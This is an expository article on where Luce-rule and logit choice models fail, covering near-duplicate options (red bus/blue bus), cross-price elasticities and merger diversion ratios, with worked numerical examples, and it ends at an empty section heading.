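# Where Luce-type discrete choice models go wrong: near-duplicate options, cross-price elasticities, expensive goods and jumps in demand

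## The Luce rule, logit and the models built on them

A discrete choice model gives the probability that a person picks each option from a finite list, such as the car, bus or train for a commute, several hundred car models, or the dwellings for sale. Ordinary demand theory deals with how much of a good people buy, and is little help in explaining which option they pick. Economists, transport planners and psychologists use discrete choice models to infer what people care about from their choices, and then to predict what will happen when a price goes up, two firms merge or a new product arrives.

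The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choice probabilities in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Each option has a positive weight, and the chance that someone picks an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the options on offer. Logit, nested logit and mixed logit, the models used in most applied work, build on this rule. They are easy to estimate and usually fit the data they are estimated on, but they can predict poorly when conditions change, mostly because of the assumptions that make them easy to estimate.

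Throughout, the menu means the set of options available to the chooser. An option's share is the probability that someone picks it from that menu, or the fraction of buyers who do.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce did not start from weights. He started from a condition on how choices from different menus fit together, which he named the choice axiom. Write P(x, A) for the share of option x on menu A, and P(B, A) for the combined share, on menu A, of all the options in a smaller set B. Then for every x in B,

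P(x, A) = P(x, B) × P(B, A)

Under the axiom, the probability that a diner orders salmon from a restaurant's full menu equals the probability that she orders a fish dish from that menu, times the probability that she would order salmon from a fish-only menu. If 40 percent of diners order fish from the full menu, and half of all diners would order salmon from the fish-only menu, then 20 percent order salmon from the full menu. The diners facing the fish-only menu include those who would otherwise order steak, and if they would all choose tuna, the equation fails.

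Suppose now that every option has a positive chance on every menu, a condition that Luce also imposed. Let T be the set of all the options under study and B any menu drawn from it. The rule follows in three lines:

1. Let each option's weight be its share when everything is available: v(x) = P(x, T).
2. By the axiom, v(x) = P(x, B) × Σ v(y), where the sum runs over the options y in B.
3. Divide by the sum: P(x, B) = v(x) / Σ v(y).

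Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no share, so only the ratios between weights matter. Dividing the share of x by the share of y cancels the sum and leaves v(x)/v(y). Under the Luce rule, the ratio of two options' shares therefore does not depend on what else is on the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) explains that it is Luce's axiom in another form. Luce defended the axiom partly as a standard of consistency for choosers, and in 1977 he called it "a canon of probabilistic rationality".

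The requirement that every option have a positive chance of being chosen is stronger than it seems. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that without it, the chooser first discards every option that some fixed ranking puts below the best, then picks among the rest by Luce's rule. With the requirement, the chooser discards nothing, so an option that is worse than another in every respect still keeps some share.

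### Random utility and logit

The Luce rule is silent on where the weights come from. An older idea, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, supplies a mechanism. Each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. In the notation of economics, the utility of option j for person i is

U(i, j) = V(j) + ε(i, j)

where V(j) is the systematic part, common to everyone (or to everyone with the same observed age, income and so on), and ε(i, j) is the taste shock, the part that no recorded characteristic explains. Psychologists tended to read the shock as real randomness in the person's mind. Economists usually read it as ignorance on the analyst's side: the buyer knows perfectly well what she wants, and the analyst cannot see all of it.

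Different distributions for the shocks give different formulas for the shares. Thurstone used the normal distribution. Logit assumes independent shocks from the extreme-value distribution, also called the double exponential, where the probability that ε is below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

Why this distribution gives the Luce rule is easy to see from a proof that Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits to Holman and Marley. Write v(j) for exp(V(j)), and write each shock as ε(j) = −ln Y(j), where Y(j) is a waiting time for an event that occurs at rate one. The option with the highest V + ε is then the option with the highest v/Y, which is the option with the smallest Y/v. But Y(j)/v(j) is itself a waiting time, for an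 event that occurs at rate v(j). So the choice works like a race between alarm clocks in which the first to ring wins. The probability that clock j rings at time t while all the others are still silent, added up over all t, is

∫ v(j) exp(−v(j)t) × Π exp(−v(k)t) dt = v(j) / Σ v(k)

with the product over all the other options and the integral from zero to infinity. That is the Luce rule, with weights exp(V(j)).

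Yellott also showed that when the data include choices among three options, extreme-value shocks are the only independent shocks that produce Luce's rule. For choices between two options, some other distributions also work. He then derived the extreme-value distribution from a weaker condition than Luce's. Suppose people are offered either one cup each of coffee, tea and milk or ten identical cups of each. If the total chance of choosing coffee is the same in both cases, and remains the same for any number of copies, then independent shocks must be extreme-value. If only the coffee is copied, however, the same rule predicts that coffee will take customers from tea and milk, an oddity that economists usually illustrate with a car and two buses.

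The independence of the shocks probably matters more here than the peculiar shape of their distribution. Luce himself had published a table in which normal shocks gave nearly the same predictions for choices between two options. In *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models*, Lu and Saito (2022) expect the difficulties they derive for mixed logit to arise in any model with independent, identically distributed shocks.

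The economist Daniel McFadden turned all this into a method for data. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In McFadden (1972), *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1974, the systematic utility depends on characteristics that the analyst can measure. A typical version for consumer goods is

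P(j) = exp(V(j)) / Σ exp(V(k)), with V(j) = β·x(j) − α·p(j)

Here x(j) lists the product's characteristics, p(j) is its price, and the analyst estimates β and α from observed choices. As rules about shares alone, the Luce rule and logit are equivalent, because the logarithm of a weight is a utility. McFadden added the link from characteristics to weights, which lets the analyst assign a weight to a product that does not exist yet.

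Suppose people in a town can buy a city bike for $500, a cargo bike for $1,500, or neither, which is the outside option. Let V be a quality score minus the price in hundreds of dollars. The city bike scores 6, so its V is 1, and the cargo bike scores 15.5, so its V is 0.5. The outside option has V = 0. The weights are exp(1) = 2.72, exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the shares in the top row of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation after a change.

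| Situation | City bike | Cargo bike | Folding bike | No bike | Cargo bike ÷ no bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.6% | 30.7% | – | 18.6% | 1.65 |
| City bike costs $50 more | 38.4% | 38.4% | – | 23.3% | 1.65 |
| Shops withdraw the city bike | – | 62.2% | – | 37.8% | 1.65 |
| A folding bike with V = 0 arrives | 42.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.65 |

The last column shows the effect of IIA. The ratio of the cargo bike's share to the share going without stays the same whatever happens to the city bike. When the folding bike arrives, every existing share shrinks by the same 15.7 percent. One would expect a folding bike to take a larger percentage of the city bike's share than of the cargo bike's, but no choice of α or β can produce that in a plain logit.

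### Nested logit and mixed logit

Nested logit relaxes IIA by sorting the options into groups whose members share part of their taste shock. Someone who likes one dwelling in a neighbourhood for reasons the analyst cannot see will probably like the dwelling next door too. In 1978 McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, derived the model as one case of a wider family. For an option j in group g,

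P(j) = [exp(V(j)/λ) / D(g)] × [D(g)^λ / Σ D(h)^λ]

where D(g) is the sum of exp(V(k)/λ) over the options k in group g, and the sum in the second bracket runs over all the groups h. The first bracket is the option's share within its group, and the second is the group's share of the market. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how independent the shocks within a group are. At λ = 1 the formula collapses to plain logit.

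McFadden's example has one dwelling in one community and two similar dwellings in another, all with the same systematic utility. The lone dwelling's share is then 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is a third when λ is 1, about 41 percent when λ is 0.5, and close to a half as λ approaches zero, when people treat the two similar dwellings as one. If one of the pair is removed, the lone dwelling's share is exactly half for any λ. The ratio between the shares of dwellings in different communities therefore depends on what else is available, which violates IIA. IIA still holds between the two dwellings in the same community, because the ratio of their shares is exp((V(2) − V(3))/λ) whatever else is on the market.

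Mixed logit, which economists also know as random coefficients logit, takes another route. It is an average of logits over people whose tastes differ. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, write it as

P(j) = ∫ [exp(a·x(j)) / Σ exp(a·x(k))] dG(a)

Here a is one person's list of tastes, including her dislike of high prices, and G is the distribution of those tastes in the population. The analyst estimates G, usually after assuming it belongs to a family of distributions, such as the normal.

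With only two kinds of people, the integral is a simple average. In a second town, half the people are commuters, whose weights for the city bike, the cargo bike and no bike are 8, 1 and 1, and half are families, whose weights are 1, 8 and 1. Commuters choose the three options in the proportions 80, 10 and 10 percent, families 10, 80 and 10, and the town as a whole 45, 45 and 10. If the city bike is withdrawn, commuters split evenly between the cargo bike and no bike, while eight in nine families take the cargo bike. Across the town, 69.4 percent now choose the cargo bike and 30.6 percent no bike. The ratio between these shares falls from 4.5 to about 2.3, because most of the people who had chosen the city bike were commuters, who value the cargo bike no more than going without. Within each group the ratio stays the same (1 for commuters, 8 for families). A mixed logit departs from IIA only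 because people differ, and each person still chooses by a plain logit.

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit with a suitable G comes as close as one likes to any model in which people maximise a random utility. Their theorem gives no practical way to choose G.

### The pure characteristics model

In all these models, each product has its own taste shock. Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, describe the shock as a "taste for the product", as opposed to a taste for its characteristics. One can think of it as an extra characteristic that only one product has and that people value to different degrees. A market with fifty products then has fifty such characteristics, and a new product always adds another, even if it is an exact copy of an existing one.

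The pure characteristics model leaves out the shock ε(i, j). In the version Berry and Pakes use, a person's utility for product j is a common part plus Σ ν(i, k) X(j, k), where X(j, k) is the amount of characteristic k in product j and ν(i, k) is person i's own taste for that characteristic. Mixed logit adds ε(i, j) to this expression. Multiplying ε by a number that shrinks towards zero makes the mixed logit shares converge to those of the pure characteristics model.

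The oldest example is Harold Hotelling's line of 1929. Suppose ciders cost the same and differ only in sweetness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and drinkers' favourite levels are spread evenly along the scale. Each drinker buys the cider closest to her favourite level. Ciders at 0.2 and 0.8 each get half the market. If a third is added at 0.6, it gets everyone between 0.4 and 0.7, which leaves the dry cider with 40 percent and the sweet one with 30. The new cider takes 20 percentage points from the sweet cider, which it resembles more, and 10 from the dry one. In a plain logit, a new cider with the same 30 percent share would leave the other two with 35 percent each.

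Real products differ in more than sweetness, and a model with no shock has its own problems with data. The model is useful mainly as a contrast, because it isolates the effect of the shock.

### Why the family is so widely used

By 1978 conditional logit, McFadden's name for his model, was already the most widely used method for choices among several options. Hausman and Wise (1978) reported this in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, which proposed a rival model. They found conditional logit's computational simplicity extremely attractive but IIA "quite unrealistic" in many situations, and both judgments have held up rather well.

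The simplicity comes first from the formulas. A logit share takes a few exponentials and a division, and a nested logit share takes little more. With correlated normal shocks, the analyst has to evaluate a high-dimensional integral for every share. Mixed logit also needs simulation, but Berry and Pakes list three advantages it still gets from the extreme-value shock: every purchase has a positive probability, the shares respond smoothly to the parameters, and the analyst can work back from market shares to the unobserved quality of each product.

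A model based on characteristics also needs only a handful of taste parameters, however many products there are. If an analyst instead lets each product's price have a separate effect on the sales of every product, the number of price effects grows with the square of the number of products, so a hundred products need ten thousand.

IIA does make estimation much easier when there are thousands of alternatives. McFadden showed in his housing paper that, if a plain logit is correct, the analyst can estimate it from the dwelling each household chose plus a random sample of those it did not choose. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use the same logit formula under the name softmax, and that game theorists use it to model players who make mistakes.

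### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a prediction for a menu, a price or a product that nobody has observed. Raising the city bike's price, withdrawing it and introducing the folding bike were all counterfactuals. A merger is another. If the maker of the city bike buys the maker of the cargo bike, its incentive to raise the city bike's price depends on how many of the buyers it loses would switch to the cargo bike, which can't be determined from current market shares alone.

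Fitting today's shares is much easier. A plain logit with a separate constant in V for each product reproduces any set of positive shares exactly, because each weight can be set equal to the share. In the town of commuters and families, where the shares are 45, 45 and 10 percent, a plain logit with weights 4.5, 4.5 and 1 fits perfectly, and so does the mixed logit that generated the shares. When shops withdraw the city bike, the plain logit predicts a share of 81.8 percent for the cargo bike, and the mixed logit predicts 69.4 percent. If everyone else keeps their original choice, the original shares are compatible with any cargo bike share from 45 percent, where all the city bike's buyers go without, to 90 percent, where they all switch to the cargo bike. Observing more buyers on the same menu would not narrow that range.

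Lu and Saito similarly note that a mixed logit can exactly match any pure characteristics model on a single menu with two products, but that the two models' predictions differ when new products enter or characteristics change.

Choices from different menus can be more informative, depending on the menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give an example with four options. If the data cover only the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, no result can contradict the Luce rule, because some set of weights always fits. If the rule is true, those weights also predict the shares on {a, b, c}, so adding that menu makes the rule testable. For instance, if a does better against d than b does, a must outsell b when a, b and c are offered together.

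A new product is harder still, because no menu in the data contains it. To apply logit to the folding bike, an analyst computes its systematic utility from its characteristics and price, then gives it a taste shock independent of all the others, however closely it resembles a bike already on sale.

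## Red bus and blue bus: adding a near copy of an option

Within a year of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu showed the problem with near copies in a 1960 review for the *American Economic Review*. In his example, a listener choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony takes the Debussy with probability 3/5. The probability is the same if the Beethoven recording is replaced by one with a different conductor, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. A weight of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven fits all three pairs. When all three records are on offer, the Luce rule therefore gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the two Beethovens 57 percent together. The rule thus predicts that adding a second recording of the same symphony makes a listener who favored the Debussy more likely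 to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

Debreu anticipated the reply that the two recordings should count as one option. He doubted that this would save the axiom, because if a theorist can redefine the options whenever the axiom fails, the axiom becomes a tautology.

McFadden moved the example to transport in the paper that introduced conditional logit. In his version, two thirds of travellers go by car and one third by bus until a second, essentially identical bus service starts. The model then predicts that the car's share will fall to a half. McFadden advised analysts to use the model only where people could plausibly see the options as distinct and weigh them independently. Later writers gave the buses colours. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who use a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, call this the best-known violation of the Luce model and credit Debreu with anticipating it.

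### One bus, two buses, ten buses

In the usual version, half the travellers drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal weights. A blue bus then starts running on the same route, with the same timetable and fare. Nobody cares about the colour, so the blue bus gets the same weight as the red one, and the Luce rule gives each option a third of the travellers.

One would expect half the travellers to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, the copy halves the original bus's share and leaves the car's unchanged. Under the Luce rule, a third of the drivers switch to a bus, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

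With n buses that differ only in colour, the Luce model gives the car a share of 1/(1 + n). That is 16.7 percent with five colours and 9.1 percent with ten, which implies that a bus company could reduce car travel just by repainting its buses. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, measured a similar dilution in an AI model that scores a list of options and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option cut the AI model's accuracy from 88 to 56 percent, partly because the extra options also changed the scores.

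The model also goes wrong when a near copy is removed. Suppose both buses are running and travellers split sensibly, with half driving and a quarter taking each bus. A logit with weights 2, 1 and 1 fits these shares perfectly. If the city withdraws the blue bus, the model predicts that two thirds of travellers will drive and one third will take the red bus. This means two thirds of the blue bus's passengers would switch to driving, when nearly all of them would actually take the red bus. A planner who relied on this forecast would overestimate the increase in car traffic.

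Copies don't change the predicted share of each kind of option when every kind has the same number of them, as in Yellott's example of coffee, tea and milk. If the analyst also lists red cars and blue cars separately, the predicted share of driving stays at one half. That share therefore depends on how finely the analyst happens to divide the buses and the cars.

### Why the car loses travellers

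In the bus example, all three options have the same systematic utility, so each traveller chooses the one with the highest taste shock. The shocks are independent draws from the same distribution, so each option is equally likely to have the highest, whatever the shape of the distribution. The car therefore gets a third of the travellers.

But the unobserved reasons someone likes the red bus, such as a stop outside her door or a wish to read on the way to work, apply equally to the blue bus. The two buses should therefore have nearly the same random shock, so the choice is effectively between one draw for the car and one for the buses, and the car's probability is one half.

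The model draws a separate taste shock for each bus, so a traveller with a low shock for one may still have a high shock for the other. Two identical buses with weights exp(V) have a combined weight of 2 exp(V), which equals exp(V + ln 2). Together they attract as many people as a single bus whose systematic utility is higher by 0.69, or more than half a standard deviation of the taste shock. Adding a second bus that differs only in its paint therefore raises predicted bus ridership as much as a sizeable improvement in the service would.

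Letting the shocks move together removes the error, and the rival model that Wise and Hausman proposed in 1978 does this with correlated normal shocks. Suppose the shocks have equal variances, the two buses' shocks have correlation r, and the car's shock is independent of both. The car wins if it beats both buses, and its two margins of victory have correlation (1 + r)/2. A standard formula for a pair of normal variables then gives the car's share:

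P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / (2π)

The car's share is a third when r is 0 and a half when r is 1. In between, it rises slowly, to 38.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5, 44.9 percent at 0.9 and 48.4 percent at 0.99. So an analyst who allows for correlation but slightly underestimates it can still put the car's share several percentage points too low.

### Putting the buses in one group

Nested logit gets a similar result with a simpler formula. The car is in one group and the buses are in another. McFadden's example of two similar dwellings is mathematically the same as the two buses, so the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). The correlation between the buses' utilities is 1 − λ², so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

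For n identical buses, the bus group's sum D is n exp(V/λ). Raising D to the power λ gives n^λ exp(V), and the car's share is 1/(1 + n^λ). The table gives this share for several values of n.

| Buses | λ = 1 (plain logit) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 30.9% | 46.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 24.0% | 44.3% | 50% |

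In the top row there is only one bus, so λ drops out of the formula and the analyst cannot estimate it from data on the car and the red bus, however many travellers she observes. She has to estimate it somewhere else, for example in a city that already has several bus lines, and hope that the value carries over.

She also has to know the groups beforehand. This is easy for a red and a blue bus, but a wrong grouping can give worse predictions than no grouping. If she groups the blue bus with the car and sets λ at 0.5, the model gives the red bus 41.4 percent and the car and the blue bus 29.3 percent each. The car's share is then even lower than the 33.3 percent it gets from plain logit. Some options have no obvious group. A shared taxi goes from door to door like a car and carries strangers like a bus, but in a standard nested logit it has to go with one or the other.

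An analyst could go further and merge the two buses into one option called "bus", the redefinition that Debreu was wary of. Analysts often merge options, as when they group every breakfast except the leading cereals into an outside option. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, give two conditions, either of which makes this legitimate. One is that nobody ranks an option from outside the group between two of its members. The other is that the group has the same members whatever the menu.

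Two colours of the same bus easily meet both conditions for merging options. An express bus and a slow one may not, because some people would rank the car between them, and the express may run only in cities that offer certain other options. Liao and colleagues simulated choices from a logit over the underlying options, then fitted a logit to the merged ones. When neither condition held, the estimates were biased, sometimes by enough to reverse the order of two options. I think this partly supports Debreu, since redefining the options is fine for true duplicates but gets riskier as the options become less alike.

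Mixed logit can come close to the sensible answer without grouping the options. Suppose half the travellers are confirmed drivers, with a weight of 99 for the car and 1 for each bus, and the other half are confirmed bus riders, with 1 for the car and 99 for each bus. The car has half the market before the blue bus arrives and 49.3 percent afterwards. It loses so little because hardly anyone is undecided, not because the buses are similar. A population in which everyone is torn between car and bus would fit the original half-and-half split just as well. Lu and Saito proved that, in any mixed logit, the remaining loss does not shrink to zero as the second bus's colour approaches the first's.

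### Experiments with similar options

Debreu's listener was imaginary, but psychologists and economists soon ran experiments with real people. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the first laboratory evidence in 1963, in *Probabilities of Choices among Very Similar Objects*. They used gambles instead of records and found that similar gambles tend to take choices from each other.

Similarity can make the Luce rule predict badly even when people choose between only two things. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave an example adapted from one by the statistician L. J. Savage. Someone is equally attracted to a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Offered Paris or Paris plus one dollar, she takes the extra dollar, say, 99 times in 100. Under the Luce rule, Paris plus a dollar then has 99 times the weight of Paris, and therefore 99 times the weight of Rome. The rule predicts that she would also choose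 it over Rome 99 times in 100, although a dollar should hardly affect her choice of city.

Rumelhart and Greeno tested this kind of prediction in *Similarity between Stimuli* (1971). They asked 234 students which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians (including Lyndon Johnson and Charles de Gaulle), three athletes and three film stars (including Elizabeth Taylor and Sophia Loren). The Luce rule has eight free weights to fit the choices across the 36 possible pairs. It fitted badly, and a model that allowed for similarity fitted much better.

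In *Preference Trees* (1979), Tversky and Shmuel Sattath reanalysed the data and compared the Luce rule with their own model. The Luce rule's misfit, measured by the chi-square statistic, was about 78, where a correct model would average 28. Their model, which added one parameter for each of the three professions, had a misfit of about 30, against an expected 25. The three extra parameters removed most of the misfit, so the Luce rule's failure had a lot to do with similarities among the people being compared.

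Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) came closer to Debreu's set-up, because it compared choices from pairs with choices from three options. Eight subjects chose repeatedly in three tasks. They judged which pattern had the most dots, selected college applicants based on scores for intelligence and motivation, and picked gambles that differed in the prize and the chance of winning it. In each set of three, two options were alike. Tversky used the choices between pairs to calculate how often subjects would choose the dissimilar option from the set of three under the Luce rule.

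The rule predicted choices well for the dots. For the applicants and the gambles, people chose the odd one out more often than the rule predicted, as Debreu would have expected. The sample was only eight people, though each made many choices. The difference between the tasks suggests that similarity matters most when people weigh several features against each other, as they do with most things they buy.

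### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's explanation was that people choose by discarding options. Each option has a set of aspects, such as a low fare or a seat with a table, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. She ignores aspects that all the remaining options share, because they don't rule anything out.

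In the bus example, the car has a single aspect with weight 1. The two buses share an aspect with weight s, and each bus's colour is a separate aspect with weight 1 − s.

1. If only the car and the red bus are running, the weights are 1 for the car and s + (1 − s) = 1 for the bus. Each gets half.
2. If only the two buses are running, the shared aspect drops out. The colours have equal weights, so again each gets half.
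3. If all three are running, the weights add up to 1 + s + 2(1 − s) = 3 − s. The traveller takes the car if she picks its aspect first, so its share is 1/(3 − s).

When the buses have nothing in common, s is 0 and the car's share is a third, as in the Luce rule. The car's share rises with s, reaching 47.6 percent at s = 0.9 and nearly a half when the buses differ only in colour and s is close to 1. The sum includes the shared aspect once, however many buses have it, whereas the Luce rule counts it for every bus.

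Elimination by aspects also gives the right result for the trip to Paris. Paris plus a dollar has every aspect of plain Paris and one more, so it is always chosen over plain Paris. When the alternative is Rome, the dollar adds only its own small weight to the Paris option.

Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived elimination by aspects by giving the aspects random utilities with independent extreme-value distributions, and logit is a special case of this model. The independence assumption is less of a problem here, because two options that share an aspect also share its random utility.

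The difficulty is finding the aspects. If the analyst does not know them and allows every possible pattern of sharing, a model of n options has 2^n − 3 free parameters. For ten options that is 1,021, compared with nine for the Luce rule. In practice she has to decide which options share which aspects, much as she has to choose the groups in a nested logit, although aspects can overlap in ways that groups cannot.

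### A dual-system account

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) presents a more recent model that fits the bus example without referring to similarity. It builds on the idea from psychology that people sometimes think carefully and sometimes choose on impulse. With probability α, the person deliberates and takes the best option on the menu. Otherwise, she chooses by the Luce rule, with weights that may reflect how familiar or conspicuous the options are.

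In their version, a train competes with the buses. On reflection the traveller prefers the train and is indifferent between the buses, but on impulse the train is less attractive, with a weight 1 − 2α times that of a bus, where α is below 1/2. If α = 0.25, the train has weight 1 and each bus has weight 2. With one bus running, the train gets 25 percent from deliberation and a third of the remaining 75 percent from impulse, for a total share of 50 percent. With two buses, it gets only a fifth of the 75 percent from impulse, and its total share falls to 40 percent.

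In general the train's share is 1/(3 − 2α), which can be anything between a third and a half. This is the formula from elimination by aspects with 2α in place of s, but it arises for a different reason. Suppose the new option is a bicycle instead of the blue bus, and the traveller likes it exactly as much as the red bus, both on reflection and on impulse. The dual-system model again gives the train 40 percent, because it does not represent the fact that two buses are more alike than a bus and a bicycle. Elimination by aspects and nested logit can give different shares in the two cases. In the dual-system model, IIA also still holds between any two options that are not the best on the menu, since they are chosen only on impulse.

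In the model, people who deliberate still choose the best product however many inferior copies are added, so its share never falls below α.

Masatlioglu and Vu fitted their dual-system model to an experiment by Roelofsma and Read, in which 88 people chose between sums of money at different delays, from 7 Dutch guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. The adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was 0.95 for the dual-system model (four free parameters), 0.87 for nested logit (five) and 0.45 for plain logit. That is a good result for such a simple model, though Masatlioglu and Vu had to supply the order of preference themselves. All six menus were also pairs, so the experiment could not test the effect of adding a copy to a menu.

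## Cross-price elasticities: where lost buyers are predicted to go

When a product's price rises, some of its buyers leave, as all of them would if it were withdrawn. The firm's rivals, its merger partners and the competition authorities want to know where those buyers go. There are two common measures. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in one product's share when another product's price rises by one percent. The diversion ratio is the fraction of buyers leaving one product who switch to a particular alternative, or to the outside option.

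When the city bike's price rose by $50 in the earlier example, the share of the cargo bike and the share going without both rose by 25 percent. Plain logit always produces this pattern, for reasons that take three steps to see:

1. The share of product j is s(j) = v(j)/D, where v(j) = exp(V(j)) is its weight and D is the sum of all the weights on the menu.
2. If the price of product k rises by a small amount d, its weight falls by the fraction αd. Product k makes up a fraction s(k) of D, so D falls by the fraction α × s(k) × d.
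3. No other weight changes. Dividing by a smaller D therefore raises every other share by the same fraction, α × s(k) × d.

A one percent rise means that d is p(k)/100, so the cross-price elasticity of any product j with respect to the price of k is

α × p(k) × s(k)

Nothing about product j appears in this formula. The diversion ratio follows from the same steps. In absolute terms, j gains α × s(j) × s(k) × d, and k loses α × s(k) × (1 − s(k)) × d. Dividing the first by the second gives the diversion ratio from k to j:

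s(j) / (1 − s(k))

The price sensitivity α cancels out of the formula, so even a perfect estimate of it would not change the predicted diversion. The formula also applies when an option is withdrawn entirely. If the car has a 50 percent share and the blue bus 25 percent, it predicts that withdrawing the blue bus would lead 50/75, or two thirds, of its passengers to start driving.

Suppose 20 percent of households buy compact car A, 20 percent buy compact car B, 10 percent buy a luxury car and 50 percent buy no car. If A becomes slightly more expensive, logit predicts that 25 percent of A's lost buyers will switch to B, 12.5 percent will switch to the luxury car and 62.5 percent will buy no car. We would expect far more of them to switch to B, since it is also a compact. But logit's prediction depends only on the four shares, so it would be the same if B were a van.

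Nevo (2000), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*, uses breakfast cereals to trace the problem to the independent taste shocks. If the price of Lucky Charms, a children's cereal, rises, logit predicts equal gains for Cap'n Crunch, another children's cereal, and Grape Nuts, a plain wholesome one, provided those two have equal shares. In a plain logit, people differ only in their shocks. Someone who buys Lucky Charms probably has a high shock for it, but her shocks for the other cereals are independent of that one, so her second choice follows the same odds as anybody else's choice among the remaining cereals.

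Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) give a starker example in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes had the same market share, a Luce-type model would predict that equally many buyers would switch to each when the price of a BMW rose.

### Close rivals in a merger analysis

Competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge whether a merger will raise prices. As Shapiro (2021) explains, a merger between the makers of brands A and B makes raising A's price more profitable, because the merged firm keeps the customers who switch to B instead of losing them. The risk of a price rise is greatest when many customers of one brand regard the other as their second choice.

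A simple measure of this incentive is the diversion ratio from A to B times the profit margin on B. This is the profit the merged firm recovers on B for each buyer it loses from A. Koh (2025), in *Merger Analysis with Latent Price*, shows that an investigator can calculate a related index from the merging firms' revenues, margins and diversion ratios, without price data. The margins may come from company accounts. The diversion ratios are often harder to find, but a demand model can supply them.

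Suppose the firms earn a margin of $4,000 on a compact such as B. Logit predicts that 25 percent of the buyers A loses will switch to B, so after a merger of A and B the firm would recover an average of $1,000 per lost buyer. If 60 percent in fact switch to B, it would recover $2,400, and the analyst would have underestimated the incentive to raise A's price by more than half.

Logit can also overstate the risk from a merger. For a merger between A and the luxury car, it implies a recovery of 12.5 percent of $12,000, or $1,500. If only 2 percent of A's lost buyers would really choose the luxury car, the true figure is $240. An analyst using logit would therefore worry more about the merger of two very different cars than about the merger of two close rivals.

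In a full logit analysis, the model's pricing assumptions also determine the margins. Koh (2024) found that, to a first approximation, a merger's harm to consumers under logit is then proportional to the change in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. A merger raises this index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If B were a luxury car with the same 20 percent share, logit would predict the same harm from its merger with A. Authorities already use the index as a rough screen, so a logit analysis adds little information.

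### Letting people differ

Nested logit gives more sensible diversion if the analyst chooses the right groups. If the two compacts share a group, the luxury car and the outside option are each on their own, and λ, the measure of independence within a group, is 0.5, then 53.8 percent of the buyers who leave A go to B. The luxury car gets 7.7 percent and the outside option 38.5 percent, still in the ratio of their shares, one to five. Other values of λ fit the same four shares equally well but predict that B gets anywhere from 25 percent of the lost buyers to nearly all of them.

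Mixed logit reaches a similar result without groups. Each person i still follows a plain logit, with shares s(i, A), s(i, B) and so on, and with her own price sensitivity α(i). The market's response is the average of the individual responses, so the diversion ratio from A to B becomes

average of α(i) × s(i, A) × s(i, B), divided by average of α(i) × s(i, A) × (1 − s(i, A))

A person adds much to the numerator only if she is fairly likely to buy A and also fairly likely to buy B. The numerator is therefore larger when the same people like both compacts than when A and B appeal to different people, even if each car's market share is the same in both cases.

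Two groups of equal size and price sensitivity are enough to show the effect. In the first, 38 percent buy A, 38 percent buy B, 2 percent buy the luxury car and 22 percent buy nothing. In the second, the figures are 2, 2, 18 and 78 percent. Averaging the groups gives the original market shares of 20, 20, 10 and 50 percent. But most of A's customers belong to the first group, where B is much more popular than the luxury car.

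| Where A's lost buyers go | Plain logit | Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | Mixed logit, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact B | 25.0% | 53.8% | 56.7% |
| Luxury car | 12.5% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| No purchase | 62.5% | 38.5% | 38.9% |

All three models fit today's shares perfectly. To tell a plain logit from a mixed one, Nevo suggests looking at three products, A, B and C, where A and B are similar and B and C have equal shares. If A's price rises and nothing else changes, plain logit predicts equal gains for B and C. A larger gain for B is evidence that people differ in their tastes for whatever A and B have in common, and the size of the gap helps to estimate how much they differ.

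### The 1995 car study

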